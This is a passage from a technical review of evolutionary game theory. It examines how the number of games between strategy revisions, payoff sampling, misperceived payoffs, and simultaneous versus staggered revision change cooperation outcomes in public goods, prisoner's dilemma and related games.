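- In a Harmony game, cooperating pays more against either opponent: 1 instead of 0.75 against a cooperator, and 0.25 instead of 0.01 against a defector. The replicator equation eliminates defectors. With $s=1$, defectors take over from almost any starting point, because they earn 0.75 in a mixed pair where the cooperator earns 0.25. Ten games between replacements are enough to restore the equation's prediction.
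- In a Stag Hunt, where it is best to do what the other player does, the equation leads to full cooperation from any start above 49% cooperators. Fewer games push this threshold towards 100%, and at $s=1$ defection wins from nearly everywhere. About 100 games are necessary to recover the equation's result.
- In a Snowdrift game, the equation settles at 19% cooperators. At $s=1$ the mixture disappears quickly and defectors take over. With more games, the population stays near the mixture for a time that grows exponentially with its size.

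In the Harmony game, the number of games at which the outcome changes hardly depends on $M$. When a population of 1,000 plays only ten games, at least 980 players receive no payoff, yet the replicator equation still predicts the outcome well. The assumption that everyone meets a representative sample of the population is therefore much stronger than necessary.

Playing single games does not change the outcome in Fontanari's model but does here, because the reproduction rules differ. When players reproduce in proportion to payoff, each player's earnings are divided by the total that everyone has just earned, and this division is far from linear when one pair provides the whole total. Roca and colleagues also checked whether the result arises only because players without a game cannot reproduce. They gave everyone a baseline fitness and found the same qualitative effects. In the Harmony game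 with $s=1$ and a total baseline of 1, which equals the combined payoff of a mixed pair, their model leads to a mixture with about 73% cooperators in a large population. Defectors no longer win, but they survive where the replicator equation eliminates them.

The same argument applies to groups. Suppose one public goods group plays between replacements, and one of its members becomes the parent with a probability proportional to payoff. If all members earned the same, a group with $k$ cooperators would supply a cooperating parent with probability $k/N$. In every mixed group, however, defectors earn $c$ more than cooperators, so the probability is lower. Since $k/N$ averages to $x$ over random groups, the cooperators' share falls on average even when $r$ exceeds $N$. For $N=5$ and $r=6$, cooperators who make up half the population supply only 41% of the parents. Under the replicator equation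 they would take over through Simpson's paradox, but here payoffs are compared only within one group at a time.

Playing fewer games does not always harm cooperation. Roca and colleagues cite a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which every player plays exactly one Stag Hunt between revisions and the population ends up cooperating. In an earlier model in which everyone meets everyone, the population ends up defecting, which is the safer option. Miekisz later showed that the outcome also depends on population size and mutation rate.

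In the Ultimatum game, Roca and colleagues found another strategy that survives although the equation predicts it won't. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In their simulation, each of 1,000 players had a fixed threshold that was both the lowest offer it accepted and the offer it made. After every $s$ games, a slightly mutated copy of the richest player replaced the poorest. Even a population that started out accepting any offer evolved thresholds of around 40% of the sum, which is consistent with experiments on people.

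The number of games is only part of the explanation. Replacing the poorest player with the richest is an extreme rule that amplifies luck, and requiring players to offer what they would accept favours high thresholds by itself. Page and Nowak had earlier found high thresholds under this requirement even in the limit of many games. The effect of the number of games is clearer when offers and thresholds evolve separately. Both then fall close to zero in Page and Nowak's model, but stay high when Roca and colleagues allow only a few games between replacements.

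### Trying out both strategies

Players can also learn without observing anyone else's payoff, by testing both strategies. A player who reconsiders plays one game as a cooperator and one as a defector, each with new co-players, and keeps whichever strategy earned more. Economists call this payoff sampling or the best experienced payoff rule. Under a different rule, a player samples other people's choices and works out the best response to them. In the basic game, that player always defects, because defecting is best against any sample.

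If $p(x)$ is the probability that the cooperative trial earns more, the equation for a large population is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=p(x)-x.$$

At $x=0.5$ in the running example, $p$ is 36%, the same as in the comparison between a random cooperator and a random defector. Under copying, cooperators disappear because they win less than half of the comparisons. Under testing, 36% of the players who reconsider choose to cooperate, and the population settles where $p(x)=x$, at about 36% cooperators.

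*Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games* (Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi, 2015) explains why defection is unstable in a group of three with $r=2$. If nobody contributes, everyone earns nothing. A player who contributes along with one co-player earns a third of a unit. When few people cooperate, a tester has two chances of meeting a cooperator during the cooperative trial, and the defecting trial usually earns nothing. The share of cooperators therefore roughly doubles at first each time everyone has tested once, and by the equation above it levels off at 28%.

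The co-player's help makes the cooperative trial look good, although a defector would have gained more from the same help. This effect requires groups of at least three. With two players and two strategies, a tester has only one chance of meeting a rare cooperator, and defection remains stable.

Mantilla, Sethi and Cárdenas (2020), in *Efficiency and stability of sampling equilibrium in public goods games*, prove that with three or more players the dominant strategy is unstable under this rule, even when that strategy is to contribute. In the running example, the rule's equation gives 36% cooperators for every $r$ between 2.5 and 5, and 64% for every $r$ above 5. Under the replicator equation, the share jumps from 0% to 100% at $r = 5$. Mantilla and colleagues regard the mixed outcome as consistent with experiments, in which people deviate from the dominant strategy whether this raises or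 lowers the group's earnings.

Testing each strategy more often removes the effect. With two trials of each strategy, a single helpful co-player no longer makes up for the cost of contributing twice, and cooperators die out in the running example. Consistent with this, *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) shows more generally that dominated strategies can persist under the rule unless the number of trials is large.

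Cárdenas and colleagues compared payoff sampling with laboratory data on common pool resource games, in which players decide how much to extract from a shared resource. In one experiment, 230 students in groups of five chose extraction levels from 1 to 8. The highest level was always best for the individual, but students chose it only 19% of the time. Payoff sampling predicts 24%, and standard theory predicts 100%.

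A rival model, in which people make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them, fitted this experiment better. But its error parameter had to be about 200 times larger in a second experiment, whereas payoff sampling has no parameter to adjust. The data do not show that people tested actions this way. The students had a table of payoffs and could have found the best action without trials. Villagers who manage such resources in daily life restrained themselves more often than the students, and the sampling model fitted them worse, which suggests that norms also influenced their choices.

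### Misread payoffs

Players may also misjudge payoffs. Under linear copying, errors that are as likely to be too high as too low cancel on average, as random variation in the payoffs does, but systematic errors do not.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, study such errors in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators see a defector's payoff as $1-\alpha$ times its true value, and defectors see a cooperator's as $1-\beta$ times its true value. Positive numbers mean underestimates. Players compare average payoffs by the Fermi rule, and for weak selection the equation becomes

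$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac w4\,x(1-x)\bigl[(2-\beta)F_C-(2-\alpha)F_D\bigr].$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0$, this is the replicator equation at a different speed. Errors change which strategy gains, because a multiplicative error grows with the payoff while the true difference between the strategies stays constant.

The same equation applies to the public goods game. In the running example, $F_D=2.4x$ and $F_C=2.4x-0.4$. Suppose cooperators see only half of what defectors earn ($\alpha=0.5$) and defectors see cooperators' payoffs correctly ($\beta=0$). The term in square brackets is then $1.2x-0.8$, so cooperation takes over if it starts above two thirds and disappears if it starts below. The starting level matters because defectors earn more when cooperators are more common, which increases the amount by which cooperators underestimate defectors' payoffs.

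Wang and colleagues find that such errors can lower an institution's cost of bringing a population to a desired level of cooperation by rewarding cooperators and fining defectors, and they derive conditions for this. In one of their examples, the benefit is 2, the cost is 1, rewards and fines are equal, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$. Without errors, the incentive must exceed 1. With errors, by their equation, an incentive of 0.65 is enough to keep a fully cooperative population stable, but cooperation needs an incentive of 1.12 to spread from very low levels. Errors of this kind therefore help an institution maintain cooperation more than they help it start cooperation.

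Players in these models misread others' payoffs. In *Perceptual rationality* (Salahshour, 2025), they can misread the game itself. Each player has its own perception of the cost of contributing and of the share that comes back, and plays the best response to the game it perceives. It contributes if the perceived return exceeds the perceived cost, whatever the others do. These perceptions evolve according to the real payoffs.

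In this simple version, players whose perceptions lead to the same choice earn the same payoff, so selection does not favor an accurate player over a mistaken one who makes the same choice. Salahshour finds that very diverse perceptions evolve and follow a power-law distribution. In a second version, players also give some weight to their group members' perceptions, so the same player may contribute in one group and not in another. Different types of player can then coexist or replace one another in cycles. Diversity often reduces contributions, especially when the dilemma is severe.

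A preprint of the study, *Perceptual Rationality* (2025), also compares versions of the second model in which players know either the cost or the benefit exactly and only their perception of the other evolves. In well-mixed populations, players in these versions overestimate the net benefit of the public good more than players in the full model do, but they also cooperate more and earn more.

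## Playing and revising at the same time, or one at a time

The replicator equation assumes that all payoffs belong to the same moment. Papers often express this by calling a model synchronous, but they use that word for three different things:

- **Simultaneous play:** the members of a group decide whether to contribute without seeing what the others do.
- **Simultaneous payoffs:** all the payoffs that players compare come from the same state of the population.
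- **Simultaneous revision:** all players, or a large share of them, reconsider their strategies at the same moment.

Whether players move simultaneously matters only when they react to each other's moves. It makes no difference in the basic public goods game, where cooperators always contribute and defectors never do. The replicator equation requires simultaneous payoffs but not simultaneous revision, since its derivation lets one player revise at a time, every $1/M$ of a time unit. If many players revise together, the large-population limit is a different equation.

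### The replicator equation in steps

Suppose that in every round a random fraction $q$ of the players revise at once by proportional copying, and that they all compare payoffs from the state at the start of the round. In a very large population, the share of cooperators moves from $x_n$ to

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+h\,x_n(1-x_n)\,(F_C-F_D),\qquad h=\frac{q}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is again the largest possible payoff difference. This is the replicator equation in steps of length $h$. Between steps, nobody responds to the changes that are already under way.

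Revising all at once does almost no harm in the basic game, because the payoff difference is constant and payoffs from the start of the round give the same comparison as up-to-date ones. With $N=5$, $r=3$, $c=1$ and everyone revising in every round (so $h=1/2.8$), cooperators fall from 50% to 11.3% in 14 rounds, compared with 11.9% in the differential equation. The share of cooperators cannot fall below zero, because $h$ times the net cost is always below 1.

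Whether the map or the differential equation is the right limit depends on how $q$ changes with population size. According to the textbook chapter *Analysis of these models*, the differential equation also covers simultaneous revision if the number of revising players stays fixed as the population grows, or if each player's chance of revising shrinks like $1/M$. In both cases, the step length $h$ goes to zero. If a fixed fraction of players revises each round, $h$ stays the same as the population grows, so the map is the right limit.

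The differential equation is usually accurate enough when a small fixed fraction of players revises at a time. The chapter simulates 1,000 players who each have a 1% chance of revising per tick, in a game that rewards matching the other player, and finds that the equation closely follows the average of 1,000 runs. The exact formulas for fixation probabilities, however, require the number of cooperators to change by at most one per step.

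### Mixtures that overshoot

Steps matter more when the payoff difference changes with $x$. Let $x^*$ be a stable mixture, and let $-m$ be the slope of $F_C-F_D$ at that point. If the population is a small distance $u$ away from the mixture, one step changes that distance to

$$(1-\kappa)\,u,\qquad \kappa=h\,x^*(1-x^*)\,m.$$

For $\kappa$ below 1, the population approaches the mixture from one side. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots the mixture at each step but ends up closer. Above 2, each step takes it farther away, so the mixture is unstable even though solutions of the differential equation converge to it.

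Under proportional copying, players switch too rarely for this to happen in the simpler games. With groups of five and a multiplier that falls from 8 to 4, the mixture is 37.5% cooperators, the slope is $-1.6$ and $\Delta$ is 3.4. Even if everyone revises at once, $\kappa$ is only 0.11. When the payoff difference is linear in $x$, $\kappa$ cannot exceed one half, because no copying probability can exceed 1.

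Under the Fermi rule, strong selection can push $\kappa$ past 2. If players compare expected payoffs, the step becomes

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+q\,x_n(1-x_n)\tanh\!\left(\frac w2(F_C-F_D)\right),$$

and $\kappa=q\,x^*(1-x^*)\,wm/2$. In the same game with everyone revising at once, the mixture becomes unstable when $w$ exceeds about 10.7. At $w=15$ the population ends up alternating between about 28% and 44% cooperators. When cooperators are rare, so many defectors switch that cooperators become too common, and the next round reverses this. If only a tenth of the players revise each round, $\kappa$ drops to 0.28 and the population settles at 37.5%.

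Revising simultaneously has the most extreme effect on players who best respond. When fewer than 37.5% of players cooperate, cooperating has the higher payoff, so if everyone revises at once, everyone cooperates. Defecting then has the higher payoff, so everyone defects in the next round, and the population alternates between full cooperation and full defection forever.

Raducha and San Miguel (2022), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, warn of similar problems on networks, where simultaneous revision can produce endless oscillations. The smallest case has two neighbours who want to match each other but start with different strategies. If both switch at once, they still differ, and they can keep swapping strategies indefinitely. If one switches first, they match. Raducha and San Miguel therefore let one random player revise at a time.

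### Cycles that widen

Games with closed orbits are much more sensitive. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors the average payoff is always zero, so a step multiplies each strategy's share by $1+hF_i$. The product of the shares, $Q=p_1p_2p_3$, which is constant along each orbit of the differential equation, becomes

$$Q\,(1+hF_1)(1+hF_2)(1+hF_3).$$

The three payoffs add up to zero, so the three factors average 1. Positive numbers that average 1 have a product below 1 unless they are all equal. So even without randomness, every step lowers $Q$ and moves the population outwards, unless it starts at the even mixture.

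The outward push from simultaneous revision does not shrink as the population grows, unlike the push from demographic noise. Suppose the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the 50% strategy beats the 30% one, and everyone revises at once by the coin-flipping rule at $w=1$, so that $h=1/2$. One round lowers $Q$ by 1.8%, about 30 times as much as noise does in a population of 5,000. A large simulation therefore loses its first strategy much sooner when players revise simultaneously than when they revise one at a time. With simultaneous revision, the time until a strategy disappears grows only like $\log M$, as it does when a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it.

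Simultaneous revision can destabilise a mixture even when solutions of the differential equation spiral into it. If the loser loses 0.8 and the winner gains 1, the even mixture is stable under proportional copying only when less than about 44% of the players revise per round. Above that, the steps push the population outward more strongly than the payoffs pull it inward.

The same happens in the optional game. Near its interior point, the population moves around the mixture at an angular speed $\omega$, and one step multiplies its distance from the mixture by

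$$\sqrt{1+h^2\omega^2},$$

which is always greater than 1. Over a full turn this adds up to a factor of about $e^{\pi h\omega}$. With $N=5$, $r=3$ and $c=\sigma=1$, a turn takes about 18 units of time, so $\omega$ is about 0.34. If everyone revises in every round by proportional copying, each turn is about 47% wider than the last. If a tenth of the players revise per round, it is about 4% wider. Even an infinite population would therefore leave the closed orbits that the replicator equation predicts, only more slowly when the steps are short.

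### One defector on a lattice

The best-known dispute about simultaneous revision concerns a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a square grid. Each played its neighbours and itself, and then all players simultaneously copied the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. Cooperators and defectors coexisted in constantly changing patterns, and for some payoffs the share of cooperators always settled at the same value.

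A year later, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance repeated the experiment with a grid of 99 by 99 players, all cooperators except one defector in the centre. When all players revised simultaneously, they reproduced the original symmetrical pattern, which was still changing after 217 generations. They then let at most one player revise at a time and rescaled time so that a generation contained the same number of revisions as before. Within about a hundred generations, everyone defected. The same happened from every starting state that contained at least one defector.

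The scores of players at a border between the two strategies help explain the difference. In the game that produces these patterns, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns $T$ from a cooperator, with $T$ between 1.8 and 2, and all other payoffs are zero. On a long, straight border, a defector in the front row touches three cooperators and scores $3T$, which is less than 6. A cooperator in the front row touches five cooperators and also plays with itself, so it scores 6.

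1. If everyone revises at once, the entire front row of defectors switches to cooperation, and the border moves forward by one row.
2. If a single defector revises, it becomes a lone cooperator with a score of only 4. The two defectors beside it now touch four cooperators each and score $4T$, which is at least 7.2.
3. The nearby cooperators in the old front row now score 7. The two defectors therefore have no one better to copy, and when the lone cooperator revises again, it copies them and goes back to defecting.

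Cooperators thus gain ground along straight borders only if whole rows switch together. Defectors gain ground at corners either way, because a defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores $5T$, more than a cooperator's maximum of 9. When all players revise at once, these two movements keep producing new patterns, but when players revise one at a time, only the defectors advance.

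Huberman and Glance argued that although clocks and seasons can synchronise metabolism and reproduction, in most social settings people act at different times and on imperfect or delayed information. A simulation that updates everyone together solves a difference equation, which can produce chaotic behaviour that the corresponding differential equation lacks. They therefore doubted the conclusions that others had drawn about territory and cooperation, and extended the criticism to simulations of biological evolution and artificial life.

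Whether simultaneous or one-at-a-time revision is the better model depends on the population. Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* treats simultaneous revision as a model of non-overlapping generations and random one-at-a-time revision as a model of overlapping ones. Annual plants fit the first description fairly well, and people who copy one another fit the second.

### How general is the effect?

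Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied in 1994 that cooperators and defectors can also coexist on a lattice when players revise one at a time, for a range of payoffs. On this view, Huberman and Glance had shown that timing matters for one set of payoffs, but not that cooperation on lattices in general depends on players revising at the same time.

Roca and colleagues tested this over a wide range of two-player games on a lattice, where each player had eight neighbours and half the players started as cooperators. Under proportional copying, simultaneous and one-at-a-time revision gave virtually identical final shares of cooperators and nearly the same course over time. When players always copied their best-scoring neighbour, the results differed substantially in only one region, which consists mostly of Snowdrift games with a strong temptation to defect. Huberman and Glance's game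 lies in that region. Roca and colleagues conclude that effects of timing are "the exception rather than the rule". They also report that other researchers had found the effect to be limited to particular prisoner's dilemmas or to players with short memories.

The step length may explain the split. Under proportional copying, only a small part of the population changes strategy in any round, so simultaneous revision comes close to revision one at a time, while players who always copy their best neighbour can switch in entire rows.

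Roca, Lozano and colleagues (2010), in *Topological Traps Control Flow on Real Networks*, simulated the same family of two-player games on two real social networks, a university's email network and a network of people who vouch for one another's encryption keys. Their main simulations used simultaneous revision, under both proportional copying and copying of the best neighbour. Here too, they obtained very similar results when players revised one at a time.

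Whether players revise all at once or one at a time can reverse a conclusion when they have more than two options. On lattices where each player either always cooperates or always defects, EvoLudo reports that the main results hold for both kinds of revision: space helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and tends to hinder it in the Snowdrift game. When players can instead have any probability of cooperating, EvoLudo finds that space lowers cooperation in the Snowdrift game if everyone revises at once, to roughly 10% compared with 30% in a well-mixed population, but raises it if players revise one at a time.

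### A public goods game run both ways

These lattice studies use two-player games, but Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices with agents changing interaction groups*, ran a public goods game with both kinds of revision. Each of the 64 by 64 players starts public goods games with its own group. Some players are "roaming agents", who may choose a new group after a round. Players copy one another by the Fermi rule, using their total payoffs from all their games.

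Miszczak shows one example of each kind of revision, with $r=6$ and 10% roaming agents, and concludes that the kind of revision strongly affects the system's stability. The roaming agents had less effect when players revised one at a time. When players chose their groups from the eight surrounding sites, the effect almost vanished for the values of $r$ Miszczak considered.

This weakens the study's main finding, that a moderate share of roaming agents lowers the multiplier needed for cooperation. Most of the evidence comes from simultaneous revision, including nearly all the runs in which players could choose partners from the whole population. But when players revised one at a time and always copied a better-earning player, roaming agents mattered even more than under the Fermi rule. So a change in timing can weaken a mechanism under one copying rule while it remains strong under another.

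### Out-of-date payoffs

Players who revise one at a time may still compare payoffs from different moments. In a simulation by Raducha and San Miguel, the player whose turn it is plays with its neighbours, then compares its new payoff with the payoffs the neighbours earned at their own last turns. Some of those payoffs were earned when the population looked quite different.

In the basic public goods game, using old payoffs doesn't affect how cooperation changes on average under the coin-flipping rule. While cooperation declines, old payoffs are higher than new ones because there used to be more contributors. A defector who sees a cooperator's old payoff is therefore too likely to copy the cooperator. The excess chance is the same for a cooperator who sees a defector's old payoff, so the two errors cancel.

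They do not cancel when the payoff difference changes with the population. Suppose that all payoffs are out of date by a time $\tau$, so that players respond to the population as it was $\tau$ ago. Near a stable mixture, the distance $u$ from it then follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-k\,u(t-\tau),$$

where $k$ is the rate at which the population would return if payoffs were up to date. This is a standard delay equation. Its solutions begin to oscillate when $k\tau$ exceeds $1/e$, and the oscillations grow when $k\tau$ exceeds $\pi/2$. In the game with a multiplier falling from 8 to 4, $k$ is 0.11 under proportional copying. Payoffs would have to be more than 14 time units old to destabilise the mixture, by which time each player would have reconsidered 14 times on average.

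In games with closed orbits, any delay in payoff information pushes the population outwards. For a small delay $\tau$, the distance from the interior point grows at the rate $\omega^2\tau$. Steps of length $h$ make it grow at the rate $\omega^2h/2$, the same as a delay of half a step. Simultaneous revision acts like a delay because all changes during a round respond to payoffs from its start, which are half a round old on average. In the optional game with $N=5$, $r=3$ and $c=\sigma=1$, payoffs that are a full round old make each turn of the cycle about twice as wide as the last.

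Huberman and Glance found a related effect on their lattice when players revised one at a time but used delayed scores. The final level of cooperation depended strongly on the delay, and longer delays led to more cooperation. If the delay lasted several generations, the population also took longer to settle. Delayed scores partly reproduce simultaneous revision, because players who revise at different times can respond to the same earlier state.

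Players also need a payoff to compare before their first turn. Raducha and San Miguel let everyone play once at the start. They warn that giving every player a fixed initial payoff instead, such as zero, can lead to considerably different results.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, tested a process in which payoffs carry over from earlier games. His players play repeated two-player games and choose their moves according to what happened in the last two rounds. At each step of the process, the following happens:

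1. One random player revises. It either adopts a random new strategy or compares its payoff with that of another player by the Fermi rule.
2. Independently, a fixed number of random pairs play.
3. Each of these players replaces its payoff with the average of its old payoff and its latest one.

The latest game thus has a weight of one half, the game before it a quarter, and so on. If one pair plays per step, a player's payoff is about one time unit old on average, so players typically compare results that are as old as the time between two of their own revisions. A player keeps its payoff when it changes strategy, so a new defector at first has a payoff that it earned with its previous strategy. In the basic public goods game, this would narrow the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors and slow the spread of defection.

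With 100 players, the average payoff fell short of the maximum in some of the games Nowak studied, but with 1,000 players it reached the maximum in almost all of them. His main simulations, in which everyone revises at once, showed the same dependence on population size. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, the average over ten runs reached the maximum in all 289 games he tried, while many games fell short with 100 players. Nowak attributes this to the variety of strategies that mutation maintains in a large population. Cooperative populations usually collapse when reciprocators drift towards cooperating unconditionally, and that variety slows the drift.

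Population size therefore mattered more than the timing of revision, even though payoffs were out of date. This result cannot be carried over to the basic public goods game, where players cannot respond to a defector. A cooperative population can be stable in repeated games because players can respond.

### Taking turns within the game

In repeated games, it also matters whether players move simultaneously, because the order of moves affects what they know when they move. Suppose two players use tit for tat, each copying the other's last move, and one defects by mistake. If they move at the same time, they then alternate, with one cooperating while the other defects. If they take turns, the second player copies the mistaken defection, the first copies that, and both defect from then on.

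Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, report that earlier studies of games with fixed payoffs found similar levels of cooperation whether players took turns or moved together. They compared the two orders of play when players' actions change the environment. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2 if the environment is rich and 1.5 if it is poor. Mutual cooperation makes the environment rich, and mutual defection makes it poor. After one cooperative move and one defection, it becomes rich with some probability. In both versions, a population of 50 revises strategies one player at a time, so only the order of play differs, not the timing of revision.

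Taking turns generally lowered cooperation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the environment, which can change between one player's move and the other's, so a player who defects at the right moment can suffer less from the damage than the other does. They also argue that staggered moves make it harder for each player to anticipate what the other will do.

The exception was when the environment responded more strongly to the latest move. Taking turns led to more cooperation than moving together if a defection always left the environment poor and a cooperative move after a defection restored it with only a low or moderate probability. In that case, a player who defected could not rely on the other's earlier cooperation to keep the environment rich.
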